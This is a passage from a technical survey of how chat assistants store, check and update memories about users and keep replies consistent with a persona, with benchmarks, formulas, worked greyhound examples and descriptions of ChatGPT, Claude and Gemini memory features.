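The share of wrong entries fell from 6.6% to 5.3%, so about four fifths of the errors remained. Invented content in the answers fell more, by 4 points. The memory lost no coverage, as one would hope from repair, but the answers omitted slightly more. Because the experiment removed the whole cascade at once, it doesn't show how much splitting and rewriting add to a plain filter.

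The cascade has two weak points. First, it compares an entry with a single turn, so "I have two rescue greyhounds" would fail in the earlier example, and the language model that repairs the entry is given only that turn too. Second, splitting an entry into single facts can hide a false connection between true facts. "I chose greyhounds because my hospital shifts are long" might become one fact about the dogs and another about the shifts, leaving the "because" unchecked. In Liu and Zhao's tests, checking single facts caught 16.5% of unsupported connections with Qwen and none with Gemma, while judging the whole entry caught 61% with Qwen and 94% with Gemma. Yang and colleagues judge the whole entry first, so an entry like this should at least fail the opening check. They also have a separate step for links between events.

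Checking an entry in more detail doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four additional facts, all true, before admitting each supported entry. Gemma's admission rate fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

### Averaging a support score

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, replace the three NLI labels with a score. They show a language model the context and a candidate fact, and ask how strongly the context supports the fact, from 0 for no support or a contradiction to 1 for full support. They repeat the question *K* times and admit the fact if the average reaches a threshold τ:

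(1/*K*) Σ *s*ₖ ≥ τ

They recommend *K* = 5 and τ = 0.7. If the five scores for "I am a nurse" were 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the average would be 0.58, which is below τ, so the gate would reject the statement.

Zhang and Li tested the gate on sets of facts, half of them false. In the easiest set, the facts came from five short texts, such as a recipe and a biography, and some of the false ones had "which is incorrect" added at the end. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, the gate kept every true fact, and only 1.2% of the facts it admitted were false. Zhang and Li treat this result as an upper bound on the gate's performance.

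The other two sets use real conversations. For each true fact, such as "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago", a language model made a false version by changing one detail, for example Sweden to Germany. It then rewrote both versions as chat messages from one of the speakers. The published precision and recall imply these counts for Qwen:

| Source of the facts | True facts admitted | False facts admitted | Share of admitted facts that are false |
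|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Persona statements from shorter chats | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

The gate kept more of the persona facts because they are explicit, for example that someone has worked as a nurse for ten years, while facts in the long conversations are often implied or spread over many turns. A larger judge, Llama-3.3-70B, did better on the long conversations, admitting 34 true facts and 8 false ones.

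In these two tests, the gate checked extracted facts against the system's memory, where Zhang and Li had already stored the correct facts. The tests therefore show whether the gate can detect a conflict with stored facts under favourable conditions. By contrast, an entailment filter that compared the extracted fact with the false message would rightly pass it, because the speaker does say that Caroline moved from Germany. A system that relied on memory as its only evidence would have trouble with new information, such as a user's first mention of two greyhounds, because nothing in memory would support it.

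Asking the question several times helped little. On the easy set, with a threshold that rises as the memory fills, going from one answer to ten cut the share of false facts with Qwen from 6.9% to 5.6%. Raising a fixed threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the share from 5.5% to 1.2%, and raising the threshold to 0.9 made no further difference. Zhang and Li didn't report the same comparison for the real conversations, where a stricter threshold would be more likely to remove true facts.

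### Choosing how strict to be

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of storing a false statement, *M* the cost of missing a true one, and *p* the probability that a statement is true. Keeping the statement has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and dropping it has an expected cost of *pM*. Keeping it is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

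The probability threshold for keeping a profile statement is 0.5 if including a false statement is as bad as missing a true one. It rises to 0.8 if including a false statement is four times as bad, and to 0.9 if it is nine times as bad.

This works only if the model's scores are calibrated, so that statements scored at 0.8 are true about 80% of the time, and they often aren't. Liu and Zhao found that nearly all of Gemma's scores were at one extreme or the other, so moving the threshold changed almost nothing. Qwen's scores were more graded, but a plain yes-or-no cutoff let through 96 to 99% of unsupported entries. A developer therefore has to label a sample of real entries, try several thresholds on some conversations, and test the chosen threshold on others.

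The sample also shows whether to use a filter at all. Filtering is better than storing every statement if the false statements it removes would have done more harm than the true ones it removes would have done good. It is better than storing nothing if the true statements it keeps do more good than the false ones it keeps do harm. The experiments above give the break-even points for both comparisons, counting statements that raters judged "acceptable" as true in the fantasy test.

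| Test | Kept: true / false | Removed: true / false | Filter is best when *F*/*M* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy characters, greedy decoding, tuned filter | 49 / 23 | 289 / 171 | 1.7 and 2.1 |
| Long conversations with altered facts, Qwen | 29 / 15 | 21 / 35 | 0.6 and 1.9 |
| Persona statements with altered facts, Qwen | 38 / 22 | 3 / 19 | 0.2 and 1.7 |
| Real memory entries, best Gemma setting | 294 / 46 | 19 / 32 | 0.6 and 6.4 |

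If the harm of a false statement relative to a missing one falls below the range, storing every candidate is better than filtering. Above the range, the filter lets through so many false statements that an empty profile would be better. If a false statement does ten times as much harm as a missing one, none of these four filters is strict enough at the setting tested. The upper limits also depend on the share of candidates that were false before filtering, which was half in the two tests with altered facts and a fifth in the test of real entries.

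On questions that depended on a particular memory, Liu and Zhao found that a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points and a missing one by 93 to 99, so neither error is clearly less harmful in those cases. But Behnam and colleagues found that only 3.4% of a random sample of messages needed anything from outside the current thread. For the rest, a missing entry does no harm, while a false one still can, because models tend to bring up stored memories unprompted. Labelling earlier messages as "memories" made models mention the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when it was irrelevant to the reply.

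How much support a statement needs also depends on its subject. A prompt in *MemGuard* (2026), which sorts memory errors by cause, gives the example of an assistant that stretches a passing remark into "User has anxiety disorder". A wrong entry about someone's health could affect advice for months, whereas wrongly recording that they like dogs might lead to one awkward question. A developer can set a higher threshold for statements about health, money and family than for those about hobbies. For an invented character, a plausible false trait may do little harm until it conflicts with another trait. When a user's job would change the answer, an assistant that knows only about the hospital shift can ask what the job is.

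## Storing and updating profiles across conversations

Suppose an assistant has stored "I have two greyhounds". In October the user says "One of my greyhounds died last week, so I only have one to walk now", and the extractor writes "I have one greyhound". Both entries pass an entailment filter because each follows from its source remark. An NLI model can detect that the entries contradict each other, but it does not explain why.

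Here the user's life has changed, but an error could produce the same pair of entries. The extractor may have taken "I only walked one greyhound this morning" to mean that the user has only one dog, in which case the old entry is still right. Or the old entry may have been wrong from the start, because the user was looking after a sister's dogs. The system has to handle the pair, often without knowing which of these happened.

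| Choice | What the memory then holds | If one dog has died | If the new entry is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | "I have two greyhounds" and "I have one greyhound" | The assistant may ask how both dogs are | The right entry survives beside the wrong one |
| Replace the old entry | "I have one greyhound" | Correct, but with no trace of the second dog | The right entry is gone |
| Merge the two | "I had two greyhounds, but one died" | Correct, with the history | The memory records a death that never happened |
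| Date them | "Two greyhounds until October, one since" | Correct, with the history | The system can restore the old entry |
| Delete both | Nothing | The assistant forgets the living dog too | The right entry is gone |

Dating does best in this comparison, but the memory keeps growing, and the model has to use the dates correctly.

### Four operations on old and new statements

Early chatbots with long-term memory mostly just added entries. *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory* (Xu, Gou and colleagues, 2022) presented a system that continuously updates stored personas for both the user and the bot. Later that year, *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) examined how a user's details change between conversations.

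One Korean chatbot talks to the same person in five sessions, supposedly one to two weeks apart. After each session, a language model summarises what the user revealed in a few short sentences. A classifier then compares each new sentence with every stored one and picks one of four operations.

| Operation | What stays | Stored sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | The stored sentence | Goes hiking every weekend | Goes hiking |
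| REPLACE | The new sentence | Doesn't have any particular health issues | Had back surgery |
| APPEND | Both | Has a dog | The dog likes carrots |
| DELETE | Neither | Had sore throat | Throat is fully recovered |

Three of the operations correspond to NLI labels, with the stored sentence as the premise and the new one as the hypothesis. Entailment means PASS, neutral means APPEND, and contradiction means REPLACE. REPLACE also applies when the new sentence entails the stored one and adds information. DELETE has no NLI equivalent. It removes sentences that are no longer useful, such as a mention of a cold that is over, which might lead the chatbot to bring the cold up again.

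An NLI model used in this way gave the right operation for 71.5% of 300 test pairs. Further training on 2,149 labelled pairs raised this to 84.1%, close to the 87.5% agreement between individual annotators and the majority label. Part of the improvement came from DELETE, which the NLI model could not output. The rest came from cases that require common sense about time. For example, "went to the hospital" makes "planning to see a doctor" obsolete without contradicting it.

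Crowdworkers then held 775 sessions with three versions of the chatbot and rated each session from 0 to 100. The average rating for whether the chatbot remembered what they had said was 56.6 with updating, 50.3 when the memory only accumulated, and 36.4 without memory. The gap between updating and accumulating grew in the later sessions. Ratings of the chatbot's own consistency did not differ significantly.

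None of the four operations works well when the stored sentence is "I have two greyhounds" and the new one is "One of my greyhounds died". PASS leaves out the death, APPEND keeps the outdated count, REPLACE leaves it unclear how many dogs remain, and DELETE removes the record of the living dog too. Bae and colleagues found some pairs of this kind, such as "Back hurts but hasn't seen a doctor yet" and "Receiving physiotherapy at the hospital". They labelled these FUSION, since the two sentences should be combined into a new one, but left them out of the dataset because they made up only about 1% of pairs.

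REPLACE can also overwrite a lasting state with a temporary one. In one published example, "Being with daughter for a while" replaces "Living alone". After the visit, the memory no longer records that the user lives alone.

Comparing sentences in pairs also misses dependencies. If the memory contains "Biscuit takes heart pills every morning", nothing in the sentence "One of my greyhounds died" links it to Biscuit, so the statement about the pills stays in the profile. Bae and colleagues give a similar example of a stomach illness and the diet a doctor ordered for it, and suggest that a graph could record such links.

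Their method also slows down as the memory grows. Each comparison took about 80 milliseconds, so checking 3 new sentences one after another against 50 stored ones takes 12 seconds, and against 1,000 it takes 4 minutes. *Effortless Integration of Memory Management into Open-Domain Conversation Systems* (2023) raised this objection and trained the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to manage the memory itself. *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) still uses the four operations, but without the original classifier. It gives them to a language model as written instructions in a prompt.

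### Rewriting contradictory statements

*Commonsense-augmented Memory Construction and Management in Long-term Conversations* (Kim, Ong and colleagues, 2024) argues against discarding either of two profile statements that seem to contradict each other. People behave differently in different circumstances, so the statements may both be true once the profile includes the circumstances.

CAFFEINE runs after each session. An NLI model compares the profile statements, and the system selects pairs with a probability of contradiction above 0.8. It starts with the statement that has the most contradiction overall and pairs it with the one it conflicts with most. It then gives ChatGPT both statements and the parts of the conversation they came from, and ChatGPT chooses how to handle them.

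When an NLI model flags two profile statements as contradictory, ChatGPT can merge them. In one example, "I am injured" and "I am healthy" became a sentence about someone who has some injuries but still goes to the gym and generally feels healthy. ChatGPT can also keep both statements and add context to each. It rewrote "I avoid the water" as a general fear of sharks and seaweed, and "I want to swim" as an occasion when the speaker overcame that fear. If the NLI model was wrong and the statements are compatible, ChatGPT can leave them unchanged.

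Kim and colleagues compared rewriting with two simpler methods on conversations that extend Persona-Chat over several sessions. One method removed every statement that contradicted another, and the other kept only the newer statement of each contradictory pair. They measured how many of the words in a generated reply also appeared in the real one (BLEU-1). With human-written profiles, fifth-session scores were 21.9 for rewriting, 21.6 for keeping the newer statement, 21.4 for removing both, and 20.5 for leaving the profile alone. In the second session, leaving the profile alone scored highest.

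In 67% of comparisons, human judges preferred CAFFEINE's replies to those of the system that removed both statements. The judges did not compare CAFFEINE with the system that kept the newer statement, which scored closer to CAFFEINE in the automatic test.

Some of the contradictions that CAFFEINE was meant to resolve came from the researchers' own method. They expanded some profiles with a commonsense model that adds likely facts, such as "I want to stay awake" for someone who drinks coffee. These guesses can contradict what the speaker said. Rewriting then reconciles the speaker's statement with the guess, when it might be better to drop the guess.

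Rewriting works for the greyhound speaker's profile because the October remark explains the change. The merged entry could be "I had two greyhounds until one died in October, and I still walk the other before work". If the conversation gives no reason for a change, a language model may invent one. Liu and Zhao's tests suggest that a later check could miss the invented reason, since their models often accepted unsupported links between true facts.

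### Keeping the old entry but marking it

Replacing a profile entry destroys the original, so a mistaken update may be impossible to undo. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes this problem in Mem0, a memory system for LLMs. One LLM call extracts possible facts from each pair of messages. A second call compares each fact with similar stored entries and chooses whether to add, update or delete. An update keeps no history, so if the extractor misunderstands how many dogs a user has and the entry is updated, the correct number stored earlier is lost.

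*MoM* ("Memory of Memory", 2026) gives the example of a personal best that improves from 27:12 to 25:50. A memory system that treats both times as current may return the old one, while one that overwrites the old time can't retrieve it later. *MoM* makes 25:50 the current value and marks 27:12 as superseded, so the system can retrieve either time and reverse the update if it was wrong.

Another memory system, Zep, stores the period in which each value held. *MoM* objects that Zep then settles every conflict by timestamp and can't leave one open. Leaving a conflict open lets the assistant wait for another remark or ask the user when it can't tell, for example, whether the user's dog has died or the extractor made a mistake.

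Old entries also help an assistant understand later remarks. In a case study from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user had retracted a preference, and the agent later had to recognise and avoid three paraphrases of it. The agent could do this because its memory still contained the preference, marked as retracted. If the greyhound speaker says "I found his old lead today", an assistant with a record of the dog's death can understand the remark. An assistant that has deleted the entry about the dog might suggest using the lead on the next walk.

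However, a model that sees old and new values together can fail to use the new one. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that when a system retrieved both without dates, agents averaged them, asked the user, or picked the old one. It provisionally recommends overwriting facts that people often revise, such as addresses. A system can get much the same benefit by storing old values but leaving them out of the prompt unless someone asks about the past.

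In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a memory that works roughly this way. Each entry has a key, such as the number of dogs, and a value, such as two. When enough new evidence under the same key contradicts the value, the system moves the entry to an archive that ordinary retrieval doesn't search.

They also describe when outdated entries make a memory worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that the system retrieves an outdated entry, η the probability that the model follows it, and *b* the benefit from entries that are still true. Memory does more harm than good when

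ξη > *b*

For example, if the system retrieves an outdated entry half the time and the model follows it in 80% of those cases, outdated entries cause errors in 40% of answers. The entries that are still true would have to improve accuracy by at least 40 percentage points to make up for that.

The table shows the share of correct results. In the first three tests, a fact or preference had reversed. In the last test, the task was to give the current value of single facts.

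| Test | Keep everything | Latest value overwrites | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool, simulated | 21.0% | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Choosing a tool, with real files | 20.3% | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 13.8% | not reported | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| Single facts | 58.3% | 89.0% | not reported | 89.0% |

The large advantage in the first two rows is weak evidence about user profiles. Fixed programs made the choices in the first three tests, so the results don't show how a language model would respond to an outdated entry. Overwriting failed in the tool tests because the system could observe that the old choice had stopped working, but nobody told it the new value. Users usually say what has changed, which is closer to the last test. A language model answered the questions in that test, and plain overwriting did as well as TEPA.

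In the preference test, TEPA scored only 3.5 points above no memory after the reversal. The published figures for no memory are inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues give 83.7% for both the reversal phase and the whole test, but also say TEPA's overall score of 91.0% differs from no memory by only 0.2 points. Whichever figure is right, the paper provides little evidence that remembering preferences helped in this test, though it shows that keeping outdated ones can do great harm.

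By default, TEPA archives an entry only after repeated contradictions. This protects the memory from a single extraction error, but one remark that a user's dog has died would not be enough to archive the entry saying they have a dog.

### How often memory systems miss a change

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested in *HaluMem* whether existing memory systems make the updates they should. They used rules and language models to invent life histories for 20 fictional users, including promotions, illnesses and changes of taste, and turned these into conversations with an assistant. The medium-sized set has 30,073 exchanges, 14,948 labelled memory points and 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of the material correct.

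Earlier benchmarks mostly tested systems with questions at the end, so a wrong answer didn't show whether the system had failed to store a fact, failed to update it or misused it. Chen and colleagues check the memory after each session, using GPT-4o to compare the stored entries with the labels. For each change in a user's life, GPT-4o uses the ten most relevant entries to classify the system's update as correct, wrong or missed.

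The conversations also contain false claims that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, and the user thanks it but names the friends as Linda and Joseph. A good system should not store Mark as one of the user's friends.

| System | Stored entries that are accurate | Assistant-only claims stored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
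|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 60.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 61.9% | 44.3% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Memobase | 32.3% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 59.6% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 60.8% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

Accuracy was below 62% for every system the researchers could measure. They couldn't measure Zep because it has no function for listing what it extracted from a session. Most errors were entries that matched none of the labelled facts. Of the entries that did match one, 86 to 92% were correct.

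Five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates, while wrong updates made up about 1% or less. Chen and colleagues mainly blame extraction, because a system can't revise a fact it never stored.

MemOS made the most correct updates, but it also stored 71,793 entries, more than three times as many as any other system. Storing so many makes it more likely to hold both the old and new versions of a fact, and to keep claims that only the assistant made. When unrelated conversation was added to bring each user's history to a million tokens, MemOS updated 65% of facts correctly but stored 71% of the false claims. Mem0's share of correct updates fell to 1.5%.

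MemOS comes from MemTensor, and six of the benchmark's nine authors work there. The data and code are public, so other groups can check the ranking.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Unlike HaluMem, which uses invented users, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had stored about real ones. Eighty users obtained their own data under European privacy law and donated it to the research. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them.

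Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with an explicit request to remember, change or forget something, so ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified these requests by searching for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that". The terms they list are in English, but 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests.

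GPT-4o then judged how well the conversation supported each entry. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings and agreed with nearly all of them. Some of the unsupported entries may have been true, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not receive.

In one case, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" on weak evidence, after a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana." It's a reasonable guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for a friend. The stored entry isn't marked as a guess, so a later update would treat it like any other fact. If the user then said "I can't stand Nirvana", this would look like a change of taste, even though the entry had been wrong from the start.

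In another entry, ChatGPT stored that someone's occupation had changed to creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. The user had asked it to give this person, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation, so probably no real person had changed jobs.

According to the paper's summary, 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". That figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, so it isn't necessarily a stronger result than the 77%. A false entry can score well on this measure. If a user says "My sister works as a nurse. I work at a hospital." and the system stores "User works at a hospital as a nurse", seven of the entry's eight words appear in the user's message, an overlap of 88%.

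The history also includes earlier memory entries, so one false entry can make the next appear grounded. When Dash and colleagues counted only the user's messages in the current conversation, the overlap fell to 63%. It fell to 47% when they counted only the message that triggered the entry. GPT-4o's average rating fell less, from 4.25 out of 5 with the full history to 4.11 with only the user's messages from the conversation.

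### How assistants' memories work now

The entries in that study came from ChatGPT's original list of saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming* that saved memories "tend to go stale over time". Since 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has also read past chats and written its own account of the user. OpenAI released a much more capable version of this process in 2026.

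The new version of ChatGPT's memory revises entries as time passes, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% in OpenAI's own tests. Accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, so about a quarter of the answers that depend on the passage of time were still wrong. Dates also help only with foreseeable changes, such as the end of a trip. The system can't record that a user's dog has died unless the user mentions it.

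Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though the summary may leave things out, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Some users can also switch back to the older list. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so to remove a fact completely, the user may have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the chats, and any files or connected apps that contain it.

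Anthropic changed Claude's memory on 25 August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported. The older version wrote one summary of the user's chats and refreshed it every 24 hours. The new version saves short files on separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The user can read, edit or delete each file.

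In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed its content from the summary. Now the entries remain until the user deletes them separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or religion. In Dash and colleagues' data, 7% of ChatGPT's memory entries contained information that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health.

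Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can enter facts in Gemini's settings or ask it to remember something during a chat. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature also lets it use past chats and connected Google apps.

In ChatGPT or Claude, the speaker with the greyhounds can say that one of the dogs has died and ask the assistant to update its memory. If they would rather not be reminded, they can use ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces future references to the dog but keeps the original chats.

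## Producing replies that agree with the persona

An agent can have "I have two dogs" in its profile and still tell someone that it has no pets. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) tested three of the best persona-based models of the time on 542 dialogues. For each dialogue, a model ranked 31 possible replies: the real one, ten that agreed with the profile, ten neutral ones and ten that contradicted it. The models ranked a contradictory reply first in 42 to 46% of cases, compared with the 32% expected from picking at random.

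The models kept to the profile's topics but not to its facts. One profile contained "I am a blonde girl with short hair". In a candidate reply that claimed brown hair, the model gave the word "brown" a probability of about 6%. In the real reply, it gave "blonde" about 0.2%. The two words came in different sentences, but contradictory words were also more likely on average, with a perplexity of 107 compared with 280 for the correct ones.

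Researchers developed the first remedies between 2018 and 2020 and tested them on models much smaller than today's chat assistants. These methods are now mostly of historical interest, though newer systems still use some of their ideas.

### Re-ranking candidate replies

Welleck and colleagues left the dialogue model alone and checked its candidate replies. An NLI model compares each candidate with every profile statement. If it finds no contradiction, the candidate's contradiction score *c*ᵢ is 0. Otherwise *c*ᵢ is the model's highest confidence in a contradiction. The candidate's original score *s*ᵢ then becomes

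*s*ᵢ − λ(*s*₁ − *s*ₖ)*c*ᵢ

where *s*₁ is the best original score, *s*ₖ is the *k*-th best, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying by the gap between *s*₁ and *s*ₖ adapts the penalty to the dialogue model's own scale. With λ = 1, a top candidate that certainly contradicts the profile drops level with the *k*-th.

Suppose the profile says "I have two dogs", λ = 1 and *k* = 3.

| Candidate | Original score | Contradiction score | New score |
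|---|---|---|---|
| I have no pets | 5.0 | 0.9 | 4.19 |
| My dogs get me up early | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| What do you do for fun? | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |

The penalty is (5.0 − 4.1) × 0.9 = 0.81, so "I have no pets" falls to second place and the agent mentions its dogs. If *k* were 2, the penalty would be only 0.36, and "I have no pets" would stay first with 4.64.

Welleck and colleagues used λ = 1 and *k* = 10 with a memory network trained on Persona-Chat. They built three sets of test dialogues, each about one kind of fact, again with 31 candidates per dialogue.

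| Kind of fact | Contradictory first choices, before | After | Real reply chosen, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessions | 32.5% | 8.96% | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| Likes | 17.6% | 4.1% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| Attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% | 35.2% | 36.4% |

This test favours the method, because the labels on the candidates come from the same triples and rules as the NLI model's training data, Dialogue NLI. The improvement was smaller when people chatted with the agent. In 100 conversations with each version, they marked 23% of its utterances as contradictory without re-ranking and 19% with it. After a statistical correction for strict and lenient raters, the figures were 25% and 16%. Some of the remaining contradictions may have been with the agent's own earlier remarks, which the method didn't check.

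Re-ranking needs a suitable NLI model and at least one good candidate. If every candidate contradicts the profile, a contradictory reply still comes first.

### Training against contradictions

Another approach trains the dialogue model itself to produce fewer contradictions. Ordinary training raises the probability of each word in real utterances, so the model never learns what not to say. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) adds examples of contradictory utterances and trains the model to lower their probability.

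Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the model gives to word *t* of an utterance, given the context and the words before it. Training minimises one of two losses, depending on the example:

- for a good utterance, −Σ log *p*ₜ
- for a contradictory utterance, −α Σ log(1 − *p*ₜ)

The weight α sets the strength of the second loss. Before weighting by α, a word in a contradictory utterance adds 2.3 to this loss if the model gives the word a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. The examples came from Dialogue NLI, with entailing and neutral pairs used as good continuations and contradictory pairs as bad ones.

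Li and colleagues then gave the model one good and one contradictory continuation and counted how often it found the good one more probable.

| Test | Good continuation | Ordinary training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a single sentence | Entailed, from the same dialogue | 72% | 96% |
| After a single sentence | Entailed, matched by triple only | 41% | 85% |
| After a single sentence | Neutral | 18% | 78% |
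| After a full dialogue | Entailed, matched by triple only | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| After a full dialogue | Neutral | 36.8% | 69.8% |

The ordinary model seems to have assigned contradictions higher probability because they repeat so many of the earlier words. After a remark about working in real estate for 12 years, it gave a near-copy with "fifteen years" a higher probability than a correct paraphrase. The penalty reversed that ranking. It had little effect on ordinary conversation, where perplexity rose from 11.4 to at most 11.9.

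In full dialogues, however, the trained model still ranked the contradiction above a neutral reply about 30% of the time. All these tests used sentences that the researchers supplied. Human raters judged related versions of the method for answer quality and general appeal, but nobody counted contradictions in the model's own replies. The model also learns any mistakes in the labels, such as treating a second job as a contradiction.

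### An imagined listener

To avoid needing contradiction labels, Kim and colleagues borrowed from the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory in which speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. For each word the agent writes, the program calculates how easily a listener could identify the agent's persona from that word.

The program compares the agent's real persona with two others, called distractors. Let *S*(*w* | *i*) be the probability that the dialogue model would give to the next word *w* if it had persona *i*, and let *p*(*i*) be the listener's belief in persona *i* so far. All personas start with equal belief. After word *w*, the belief becomes

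*L*(*i* | *w*) = *S*(*w* | *i*)^β *p*(*i*) / Σⱼ *S*(*w* | *j*)^β *p*(*j*)

where the sum runs over all three personas and β controls how much a single word can change the belief. The agent then chooses its next word by the score

*L*(*i* | *w*)^α × *S*(*w* | *i*)

where *i* is now its real persona and α sets the listener's influence. Here is an invented example for an agent with two dogs that has just written "I have", with α and β both set to 1.

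| Next word | Probability with the real persona | With distractor 1 | With distractor 2 | Listener's belief in the real persona | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.071 |
| no | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.038 |

The dialogue model alone would have written "no". The listener calculation favours "two", because "no" would fit the other personas at least as well.

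The result depends on the distractors. If the distractors also had two dogs, the word "two" would get no boost. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to choose helpful distractors, so the method needs some training, though not of the dialogue model. They also combined it with the re-ranking of Welleck and colleagues. The table shows how often each model's first choice was contradictory.

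| Dialogue model | Unchanged | Listener | NLI re-ranking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 46.3% | 24.5% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| TransferTransfo | 46.5% | 19.7% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Blender | 42.4% | 19.6% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

When the listener method was used alone with random distractors, 30 to 34% of the top-ranked replies still contradicted the persona. Re-ranking did much better, but its NLI model had an advantage because its training labels were made by the same rules as the test labels. Human judges rated 250 of TransferTransfo's replies on a scale from −1 (contradictory) to 1 (consistent). The listener raised the average rating from 0.53 to 0.61.

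The method can also use the agent's earlier replies instead of a profile to reduce self-contradiction. This lowered the share of Blender's first choices that were contradictory from 42.4% to 26.4%.

A high α makes the agent talk more about its persona but make less sense. One profile mentioned special cats and a love of building houses. With α at 8, the agent wrote "i build houses for my cats", and at 10 it wrote "construction workers earn 5 cats". Even at a normal α, a reply that fits the persona can be a bad one. When a partner said they were a recovering alcoholic, the agent answered that it worked in a company and was "a workaholic". The unchanged model said it was sorry to hear that, but then contradicted its profile by claiming to be a retired athlete.

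### NLI scores as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. The model writes a reply, a program scores it, and training raises the probability of replies that score well. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used an NLI model to provide part of the score:

*R* = λ*N* + (1 − λ)(max *E* − max *C*)

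*N* is a second classifier's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the reply. The NLI model compares the reply with each profile statement, and *E* and *C* are its confidence in entailment and contradiction. The formula uses the highest *E* and the highest *C* across the profile statements.

For a profile with "I have two dogs" and "I am a nurse", the NLI part of the reward might come out as follows.

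| Reply | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | NLI part of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| My two dogs keep me busy | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| How was your weekend? | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| I have no pets | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.93 |
| I walk my two dogs, then teach my first class | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A neutral reply scores about 0, so the reward encourages the agent to bring up its profile even when a question about the other person would be better. The last reply contradicts one profile statement but supports the other, so the two effects cancel and it also scores about 0. The naturalness classifier doesn't correct for irrelevance because its only input is the reply, without the message before it.

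The score applies to a whole reply, but training requires an estimate of how much each word helped. Song and colleagues therefore had the model finish each partial reply in several ways and averaged the scores. They also kept training on human replies, because training on the reward alone was unstable. They report that their model outperformed several other generative models in automatic and human tests, especially on consistency.

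### Rewarding consistency over a whole conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues applied this approach to a current kind of model, replacing the NLI classifier with an LLM judge and giving a reward at every turn of a long conversation. They trained the model to play a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy, all of whom other AI systems might practise on. Simulated patients tend to be "cured" after a few turns, which makes them poor practice for a counselling system.

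Let *J*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge finds *y* consistent with *x*, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the persona in the prompt, and *r*₁ to *r*_T are the speaker's utterances. The three metrics are

- prompt-to-line consistency: (1/*T*) Σₜ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ)
- line-to-line consistency: (1/(*T* − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ), where *t* runs from 2 to *T* and *i* covers all earlier utterances
- Q&A consistency: (1/*TK*) Σₜ Σₖ *J*(*a*ₖ, *â*ₜₖ)

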